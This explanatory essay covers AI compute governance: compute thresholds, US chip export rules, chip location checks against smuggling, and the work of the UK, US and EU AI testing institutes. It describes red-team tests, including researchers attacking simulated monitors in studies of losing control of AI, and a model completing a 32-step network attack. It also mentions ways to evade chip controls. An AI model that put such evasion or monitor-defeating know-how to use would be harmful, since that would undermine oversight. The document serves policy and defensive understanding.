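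Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists the EU's threshold as in force and describes the UK's approach as still emerging and non-statutory. If the compute behind leading models doubles every six months, developers will cross the tenfold gap between the EU and California thresholds in only about 20 months.

### What the thresholds miss

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the amount needed halves every eight months, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 3.5 × 10^24 a year later, and the EU's presumption would no longer apply to it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recognises this problem but still favours thresholds if regulators can revise them quickly. The Commission can change the EU's threshold by a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law.

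A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in mid-2026. At METR's rate of one to two weeks per evaluation, a single team would need at least three years to test 165 models once. A regulator may therefore want to raise the threshold to limit its staff's workload, while algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. Chip experts can describe both trends, but whoever manages the regulator's budget has to decide where to set the threshold.

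Compute used after training is a harder problem. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or tries many answers and picks the best. Ansari suggests that this might give a model trained with 10^24 FLOP an ability that would otherwise take 10^26. The ratio will vary a lot between tasks. None of the three regimes he compares (the EU's, the revoked American order and the UK's) attaches duties to compute used after training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that people also disagree about whether a threshold should count further training after the main run. California's law does count it.

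Companies might also train a model in stages with different cloud companies, keeping each stage under the threshold. Tim Fist, an engineer who moved into policy, describes this possibility in MATS's *AI Governance*, a list of research projects. He compares it to the way some American bank customers break up a large sum because banks have to report transactions above a certain size. Cloud companies could report any customer running at high speed, and an agency could add up the reports. Here, knowledge of money-laundering law helped an engineer spot a weakness in a technical rule.

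Regulators mostly have to trust what companies report about their training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check those figures or to confirm that a company has disclosed every training run.

Supporters usually reply that a threshold is only a first filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts that it is imperfect and argues that lawmakers use it mainly because it identifies potentially dangerous models easily. This is a good defence of using a threshold to trigger testing, but a weaker defence of a ban, because a banned model never gets the chance to pass a test. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would prohibit training above a specified amount of compute. These limits range a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27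 FLOP. Better measurement of compute would not settle that difference, which probably reflects disagreement about how much risk to accept.

### How a chip slipped past the export rules

The US chip export rules show what can happen when a company's engineers read a rule more closely than the government expected. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued limits on AI chips for China in October 2022. A chip fell under the main limit only if it met both of these conditions:

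- **Processing performance of at least 4,800.** This is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.
- **A transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second.** This is how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips.

The transfer rate made technical sense as a criterion because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a chip with slow connections is less useful for this. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a processing performance of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, with the same processing performance and a lower transfer rate.

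| | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing performance | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Transfer rate | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| October 2022 rule | Covered | Not covered |
| October 2023 rule | Covered | Covered |

If an export rule covers only chips that meet two conditions, a company will look for the condition that is easier to avoid. Nvidia could cut a chip's transfer rate by a third and still sell it with all its processing power. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a year to respond.

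The October 2023 rule dropped the transfer test, so it covered any chip that scored at least 4,800. It also added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this, a company could have sold several small chips in place of a large one. For example, a chip with half the A100's area and half its performance would score 2,496, which is under 4,800. The rule would still cover it, because its density would be about 6.0, the same as the A100's, and the rule also covered chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

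Nvidia adapted again with the H20, which had far less processing power but fast memory. Fast memory matters a lot for running a trained model, and the 2023 limits didn't cover it.

Before publishing a rule, officials could ask chip designers to sketch the best chip the rule would still allow. This exercise might have anticipated the A800. The designers should not work for a company that plans to sell such a chip, which rules out many of the people who know most. Officials would then have to decide whether closing the gap is worth the harm to sales of ordinary products such as gaming cards.

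### The export rules in late 2026

The January 2026 rule kept the measure of processing performance that engineers had supplied for the 2023 controls, but politicians chose a different threshold and relaxed the policy. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government got 25% of the money, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licences for such chips. It now considers applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and has memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the score that triggered the 2023 controls.

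The conditions for a licence mostly concern sales and inspection rather than chip design. According to the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the company ships to American users. The buyer has to screen its customers, and an independent laboratory has to check every shipment before it leaves the United States.

BIS has also tightened other parts of the rules:

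- **Chinese companies abroad.** BIS (2026) confirmed in May that exporters need a licence to supply a company with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips are going.
- **Remote use.** In November it issued rules to stop companies from getting round the controls by renting computing power in other countries. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

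Congress may soon override part of this. One bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. These chips are a generation ahead of the H200. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia has already stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

### Finding a chip from the speed of its reply

An export licence does little if the chips are then moved to another country. BIS can send inspectors to check, but they can be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the alleged scheme, in which dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers replaced equipment that was already gone. One defendant allegedly posed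 as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

A dummy server can't answer a coded message. Advanced AI chips contain a secret key that lets them prove their identity, so a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, can send a chip a challenge and time the reply. The message has to travel to the chip and back, and nothing travels faster than light. The greatest possible distance is therefore:

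distance ≤ speed of signal × reply time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and signals in ordinary optical fibre cover about 200. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres away through ordinary fibre, or 600 kilometres away over a perfectly straight link at the speed of light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

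A slow reply proves much less, because the chip might be in China or next door on a congested network. The method can therefore show that a chip is in a permitted location, but it can't prove that a chip is in a prohibited one.

There are several ways to cheat. Someone who extracted the secret key could have a machine in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen, so the key must never leave the chip. Someone who took over a landmark server could falsify the times. Avellar and Grunewald add that private fibre links could shorten the delay and make a chip seem closer than it is. Inspectors can avoid being fooled by this if they base their distance estimates on the speed of light instead of typical internet speeds.

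The method also has a practical limit, which is that the chip must be switched on and connected, so it can't be tracked while stored in a warehouse. Another is precision. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

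Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to write and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They want BIS to use the replies as a first warning and to follow up with video or on-site inspections.

They also describe a method that needs almost no new technology. BIS would pick chips at random from a register and ask their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips were in China would struggle to get them back in time. Operators already remove faulty chips, and a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. An engineer can use this figure to show that a few extra removals would be manageable, and a diplomat would know whether the embassy has a secure room and anyone trained to recognise a fake.

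### The legal questions and the bill in Congress

A reply time shows where a chip is, but the law often depends on who owns or uses it. A chip in Kuala Lumpur may belong to a company headquartered in Beijing, or a customer in China may be renting it. The reply time would be the same whoever owned or rented the chip, so officials still need to check customers.

Location data could also change who is liable. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers generally aren't responsible for a chip after someone resells it, unless they know that the reseller plans to divert it. Companies must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they can't deliberately avoid seeing them. If Nvidia receives the reply times, a chip that stops responding might become a warning sign. A company's lawyer may therefore worry that a tool engineers see as a source of information will lead to lawsuits.

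The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some form of checking. Legislators introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia was apparently more positive in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former physicist, said its representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

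Foster's account suggests why technical knowledge inside a legislature matters. A member with no technical background would have had little to go on but the association's letter. Foster could discuss how the method works and hear a different answer. But the story rests on his word, and a working prototype from an independent engineer would be better evidence than either side's statements. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the method already works on Nvidia's H100.

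On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or which chips it would cover.

The Chip Security Act may not lead to pings at all. The March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows several kinds of "chip security mechanism", including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random, because a smuggler who knows the date can prepare for it. That seems right, especially after the Super Micro case. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to act, but would require techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the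 date it becomes law. A court might read this as excluding better methods that arrive later, and an engineer would probably want to change that wording.

People in this debate also confuse different kinds of control. In 2025 Nvidia argued against building "kill switches and backdoors" into chips because hackers could use them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, while a location check only requires the chip to reply, although it still adds software that someone might attack. A legislator who hears that "chip security" is dangerous should ask which of these the speaker means.

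On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal, Scott's approval was the last one needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The measures were not yet law as of 4 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group who gave at least a couple of them up to a 65% chance of passing.

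The timing owes a lot to politics. The engineers already had a method when Congress wanted one, much as the seismologists in Geneva already had a network for the test ban.

### From one researcher's proposal to shared projects

Much of the current work on checking compute follows a pattern that Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, set out early. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asked how a government could confirm that nobody had trained a forbidden model, without seeing companies' secrets. (Chinchilla is the name of an AI model.) The proposal works in stages:

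1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training, including the data and settings.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that the snapshots match the record.
4. Governments track chip sales so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them, or 1%. The chance that a random sample of 300 misses all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company could use fewer chips to avoid detection, but the training would take longer, giving inspectors more chances to catch it.

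Shavit drew on the inspections that let countries use nuclear power while others check that they aren't building bombs. He was also responding to the October 2022 export rule, which kept chips from harmless and harmful users alike because nobody could tell them apart. If the United States and China could agree on permitted uses and check that both sides complied, they might be able to relax the restrictions.

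He presented the design as a list of unsolved problems and invited counter-proposals, which made it easy for others to take on one part. Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, research institutes and universities, then included such ideas in a wider list of policies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that governments now track chips that lack the necessary security features. It also advises against putting AI data centres in sensitive military sites, where foreign inspectors would have little access. A defence official might well prefer such a site because it is secure, so the two professions would have to weigh security against access for inspectors.

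Avellar and Grunewald's 2026 paper is closest to what an agency could use. For each method, it lists the steps and who would perform them, whether BIS, the exporter, the chip maker or an independent auditor. It also starts from BIS's small budget and outdated technology. Shavit's paper leaves most of this open, as expected of a first design.

Mentoring is one way into the field. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, has a stream run by Mauricio Baker and Anjay Friedman of the research institute RAND. They offer one or two hours of individual meetings a week in Washington on how to check that AI compute is being used as agreed. They look for people with experience in areas such as cybersecurity, chips, arms control or US government. Possible projects range from studying whether a method would work to recommending what an agency should do next.

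A fellow from a chip company or an export control office could teach these mentors something, although the programme is set up for the mentors to teach the fellow. Baker, Friedman and Fist all moved into policy from technical backgrounds. Judging by their biographies, none has run an export control office or drafted legislation for a living. This may be why the field has many designs for checking chips but fewer answers about who would pay the inspectors. Ansari similarly complains that, in research on AI after training, computer scientists treat governance as an engineering problem and policy scholars treat the technology as a black box.

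### Sceptics and replies

Some critics doubt that compute will stay important enough to govern. Hooker objected to California's threshold partly because the link between compute and risk keeps changing. Sastry and colleagues accept that specialised models can be dangerous without much compute, and Shavit adds that once someone has copied a trained model, it can run on consumer hardware. Monitoring large training runs would do little about either problem, but it could give governments early notice of the most capable new models, as long as developers still need such runs to build them.

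Others worry that detailed monitoring could expose trade secrets or personal data, and that an authority that decides who gets compute would have a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing, using methods that protect privacy, and regularly reviewing any controls on compute. These limits are sensible, but a government could ignore them once it had the tools.

Honest customers also face extra work. Richard Rudometkin, who sells servers for an American company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now have to go through another layer of compliance. He worried about "vilifying an entire region", though he would accept Nvidia's tracking tool if it helped his customers get their chips. A policy analyst who talked only to engineers might never hear about this problem.

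The most common technical objection is that determined smugglers will get round any check. Avellar and Grunewald reply that a check is still useful if it makes smuggling more expensive. This is convincing for export controls, where each diverted chip adds only a little to what the other side has, but much less so for a treaty that bans a dangerous model, because one successful violation could be enough.

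If more of a model's ability comes from compute used after training, governments will need to look at how people use models as well as how companies train them. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control this use and found that 15 already rely on technology that a major provider sells or runs. None was adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. Monitoring individual requests would intrude on users' privacy far more than counting the operations in a training run, so privacy lawyers would need to join the engineers much earlier than they did for chips.

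## How do government AI institutes combine researchers and civil servants?

Several governments now employ AI researchers to test models, because the number of operations used to train a model gives only a rough idea of what it can do. The researchers and the officials who use their results have the same employer, so they can teach each other all year rather than only during a visit or fellowship.

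The main example is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart has far less money and had a chaotic 2026. The EU's AI Office has legal powers that both lack, but few people to run tests.

### A laboratory inside a ministry

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the pace of AI development "was surprising even to them". He announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it took its present name.

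AISI began as part of the science ministry. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that ministry and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The Cabinet Office now both tests how dangerous AI is and promotes its use. It also leads on AI strategy and on getting the civil service to use AI, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

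In mid-2026, the leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came from government, AI companies and academia. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team and was also the prime minister's AI adviser. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, came from the University of Oxford. The institute says its policy and operations staff include people from Downing Street and the national security services.

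The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute had roughly 100 employees, but the institute's own description lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The two figures agree only if the newspaper was counting technical staff alone.

Below the senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. Many turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, and some call their time in government a "tour of duty". But £145,000 is far more than most civil servants earn, so a researcher may well earn more than the official who decides whether to take their advice.

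AISI can offer other things that researchers want. It has £66 million a year, priority use of public supercomputers, early access to new models, and senior officials who want to hear the results. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. He leads a "red team", a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

### Geoffrey Irving's two years

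In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving recalls that when he was deciding whether to join, most of AISI's technical staff were already testing models, so he asked what would be left for him to do. Someone replied, "What do you think?" and he wrote a long list on the whiteboard.

Irving started in April 2024. Within days, colleagues asked him to help with the wording of the Seoul Commitments and make sure the technical details were right, according to his later account, *Reflections on AISI* (2026). In them, 16 AI companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Irving does not say what he changed, but a researcher might notice, for example, that a promise to test a model "before release" could leave out months in which the company's own staff were using it. He then went to the summit in Seoul with the British delegation.

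At first, about 80% of Irving's technical advice was on safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The rest ranged from the statistics of evaluations to how fast AI might advance. By 2026 the split had reversed, with 20% of his advice focused on how to make AI systems behave as intended and 80% covering a broad range of topics across most of AISI's research teams.

These percentages describe his technical advice, not a shift into policy work. They suggest that a senior researcher in government has to be useful well outside one specialty. Technical fellows in Congress face the same demand with less support, because they are often the only technologist in the office.

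Irving also used to think that leaving DeepMind meant giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because the best research needed a company's models and computing power. He now calls this "a bad take". Some work goes more smoothly inside a company, but he thinks that shared habits and some groupthink lead company safety teams to try only a narrow range of approaches.

He learned that a government institute has to earn its freedom, and that one that uses its unusual freedom to get results tends to be given more. He also found that bureaucratic friction had eased in many ways. Some of his favourite experiences were meetings where machine learning researchers, civil servants, lawyers and policy staff worked out together how the government should deal with AI.

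Both accounts end by encouraging readers to apply for jobs at AISI, so they probably leave out some frustrations. Irving is leaving for family reasons to start a nonprofit in California and will keep advising the institute.

### How a test becomes joint work

An evaluation needs both professions because a model can pass or fail thousands of tasks that no government cares about. The process goes back and forth in practice, but a simplified version has four steps:

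1. **Officials state the worry.** A security official might ask whether a new model would let a small criminal gang break into a ministry's network.
2. **Specialists describe how the harm could happen.** People who have defended networks divide an attack into stages and explain which ones usually stop amateurs. A model that helps only with the easy stages adds little danger.
3. **Researchers build the tasks and run the model.** They set up a practice network, choose the model's tools, decide how many attempts it gets, and record how far it gets each time.
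4. **Officials and researchers decide what the result supports and who may see it.** The company may need the details to fix a problem, while a minister may need two sentences and the public may get only a general finding.

The third step can take several forms. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, describes three that AISI used on the 16 models it tested that year. Automated benchmarks assess a model quickly using hundreds of questions. In red-teaming, experts on a threat work through realistic scenarios with the model. Human uplift studies, which resemble medical trials, measure whether people with AI do better at a potentially harmful task than people without it.

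An uplift study shows why the fourth step needs both sides. Suppose that 60 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that takes similar skills to a dangerous one. Half of them use an AI model, and 12 of those 30 succeed, compared with 6 of the 30 who work without it. (The numbers are invented.) The success rate has doubled from 20% to 40%, which sounds alarming. The margin of error on the difference is:

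1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 30 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.23

The true difference could be anywhere from a drop of 3 percentage points to a gain of 43. With 300 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to a gain of 13 to 27 points.

A researcher might want to wait for the larger study. The official might point out that recruiting 600 people would take months and the company plans to release the model in three weeks. They could agree to ask the company for stronger safeguards now and drop the request if the larger study finds no effect. Neither might have reached this plan alone, because the researcher may not know what the government can ask for, and the official may not know how weak the first result is.

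The kind of test also depends on how well people understand the risk. Irving explains that AI companies broadly agree on how people might misuse models for biological weapons, and already have safeguards that AISI can try to break. There is much less agreement about whether and how people might lose control of AI systems. When AISI began to study this, no company had defences against it, so one team of researchers had to simulate defences, such as monitors, for another team to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started to use similar monitors. Officials who read AISI's results should know whether a test attacked a real product's defences or ones that researchers simulated.

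Ilott and Leung say that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that AISI never endorses a model as safe. A minister could easily forget this when trying to reassure the public.

### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The New York Times, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. AISI published findings six days after the announcement.

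The worry was clear in this case, and the specialists already had a way to measure the risk. The newspaper describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

This supports the claim that such models can carry out a long attack in which each step depends on earlier ones. It is weaker evidence about how they would perform against a real company, and an official should ask whether anyone was defending the practice network and how often the model failed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear how much the ability to find them had improved in practice.

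AISI could publish quickly partly because it had built its tests before it needed them, as the seismologists in Geneva had. Security experts cited the findings widely, and Irving says officials in Britain and elsewhere picked them up too, though he doesn't name a decision that the findings changed.

### What officials report learning

Officials have published much less than Irving about what they learned, and most of what they have said is in interviews and speeches. Leung, who worked on both sides, told The New York Times that what keeps her up at night is how fast the technology moves compared with governments.

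The best public example of an official using the institute's advice came on 30 November, when Burnham read a parliamentary committee the conclusion of a briefing from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors warned that by using AI to build their next models, AI companies had brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months". They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems.

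Burnham kept the directors' caveat when he told the committee that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Prime Minister's Office's written announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), leaves out those words. It uses "could" in places, but it also quotes Burnham as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Most of the uncertainty expressed in the briefing and the speech is therefore missing from the press release, which AISI's staff might do well to check too.

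AISI got new work along with the advice. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree an AI compact in 2027, and AISI will publish details of proposed international standards for discussion. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Irving's first week checking the Seoul wording was good preparation for this kind of work.

Officials also contribute expertise. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations deal with cyberattacks, are working out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such an incident could spread faster and more widely than those governments usually handle. AISI's researchers know how an agent might behave, and the centre's staff know whom to contact in an emergency and which services must stay online.

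### The American centre in 2026

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence".

The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has also struggled to keep a leader. One director lost the job within days of starting in April. Bennet reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, though a department official said his appointment had been interim from the start. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency,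 became acting director. Commerce officials hoped to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none in early November.

Each time an institute changes directors, the new director has to learn what the testers can and can't measure, and the testers have to learn what the director needs and whom the director answers to. Several changes in one year leave little time to use what anyone has learned.

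In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official explains that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. In November two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

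The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress started asking why in August. The administration completed its voluntary framework for testing advanced models that month but was still keeping it secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The centre's researchers may still be teaching the White House a great deal, but legislators and outside scientists can no longer learn from their reports.

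### Europe's shortage of testers

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has strong legal powers but a small evaluation unit. AISI has about three times as many technical people but no power to make anyone cooperate.

| | UK AISI | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Cabinet Office | Commerce Department, with growing White House control | European Commission |
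| Known size | More than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | $10 million a year | 36 staff in the evaluation unit |
| Access to unreleased models | Companies agree to it | Companies agree to it | Companies agree to it, or the Commission uses its legal powers where they apply |

Hiring is harder for the Commission than for AISI. When it advertised for technology specialists in 2024, it offered posts as contract agents. These staff are paid on a common EU scale and generally have to be EU citizens, so the Commission could not easily have hired an American such as Davies.

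The AI Act partly gets around this by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. But the Commission's own staff still have to choose the experts, set the question and judge the answer. A lawyer who demands a company's test records also needs a colleague who can tell if an important record is missing.

### No power to demand a model

Many critics think AISI's work is insufficient, and its lack of legal power is an obvious reason. Ilott and Leung wrote on its first anniversary that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, which would help give it "the power and independence" it needed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that two years later it still relied on companies' goodwill.

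That goodwill ran into trouble in September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". The administration also wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

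AISI regained access after 17 days. The Straits Times reported on 12 October that the administration had dropped its request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The same day, a British minister confirmed that AISI was testing the newest models and credited work with the companies and the US government. The researchers needed colleagues who knew how to negotiate with Washington, because a better test could not have solved this problem.

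A British law might not have solved it either. Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced a British order and an American request at the same time, and most of their staff and computers are in the United States. Britain could ban untested models from its market, but early access is useful mainly because AISI learns about a model before anyone can buy it. A legal power would probably help more against a company that was merely reluctant.

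### Dependence on the companies

Companies also control what AISI learns about the models it receives. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers get no information about how companies train the leading models, while AISI says its partnerships give it "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be partly true if companies describe their safety methods but not their training data. An official should ask what information AISI lacked before relying on one of its results.

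Testers who need a company's continued cooperation have a reason to be lenient. AISI doesn't seem to have been very lenient, since it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and Davies says that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". But this is the institute's own account, and outsiders can't see the results it keeps private.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help British firms become trusted testers and do more research on how to check companies' claims about their models. AISI already gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which other governments and some leading developers use. They also warn against spreading AISI's technical staff too thinly, which seems a real danger now that Burnham has offered the staff's help to other countries.

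### Secrecy and old loyalties

AISI has good reason to keep some results private, because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help anyone who wanted to do it. It shares much of this research only with certain government agencies and companies, so other scientists can't check it for mistakes. Readers were able to question denaturing in 1946 because the State Department had published the plan.

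The American halt in publication is harder to defend, because the centre used to publish reports on how safely AI systems performed. An institute can usually publish which model it tested, when, the general method it used and the broad result, while leaving out details that would help an attacker.

Some of AISI's leaders have had ties to the companies whose models it tests. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Selling meant giving up a large gain, since the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion.

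Researchers can remain loyal to a former employer even after selling their shares in it, and technical fellows in Congress have the same problem. AISI's mix of backgrounds offers some protection. For example, a former GCHQ officer has less reason than a former DeepMind researcher to trust DeepMind's explanation, and could sign off the tests of DeepMind's models.

### Close to power

Leung's two jobs linked the testers directly to the prime minister. She could explain a result to him and then tell her colleagues what he had found confusing. But she also had to advise him on economic growth, which can conflict with warning him about the technology that is supposed to produce it. She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security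 Institute* (2026).

Some critics fear that the American centre's move towards the White House will lead officials to alter or bury findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a president who listens closely to an institute may also decide what it can publish.

The British letter does not settle the matter because, although Burnham asked AISI to publish it, the letter supported a warning he wanted to give and a G20 agreement he wanted to lead. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed him, for example that an AI system his government had bought was unsafe. AISI also has its own interest in being heard, because governments tend to give more money to bodies that warn of serious dangers.

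A board split evenly between the political parties, like the one that oversaw the US Office of Technology Assessment, could decide when AISI publishes. The prime minister would hear its advice first but could not keep it from everyone else.

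## What does writing papers together across the two fields achieve?

Technical researchers and policy specialists can learn from each other by writing a paper together, even if they work for different employers. Coauthors have to agree on wording, so they are more likely than people in conversation to notice when they use the same word in different ways.

Joint papers on AI mostly take one of three forms. A research agenda lists problems for others to solve, a policy proposal recommends an action, and a consensus report sets out what experts agree on. Much of the evidence of what authors taught each other comes from method sections, contributor lists and disclaimers, because authors rarely describe it.

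### A research agenda with 33 authors

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists 101 research questions whose answers would help governments oversee AI. Anka Reuel of Stanford and Ben Bucknall of Oxford led the work. Their 31 coauthors came from universities, AI companies and policy institutes. They included Sara Hooker, who criticised California's compute threshold, and Tim Fist, the engineer who moved into policy.

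The first literature search for technical work on AI governance turned up nothing. Reuel and Bucknall then drafted a list of abilities that a government or an outside tester needs, such as assessing a model or verifying a company's claims, and asked five experts in AI and governance to find faults in it. In response to the comments, they sorted the abilities by what they apply to: data, compute, models or deployed products. For example, checking where a chip is and checking what text a model learned from are both "verification", but they need different specialists. More than 30 researchers and practitioners, including the coauthors, refined the list in interviews and focus groups. One result was a clearer definition of "operationalisation", which means turning a legal or political goal into technical requirements.

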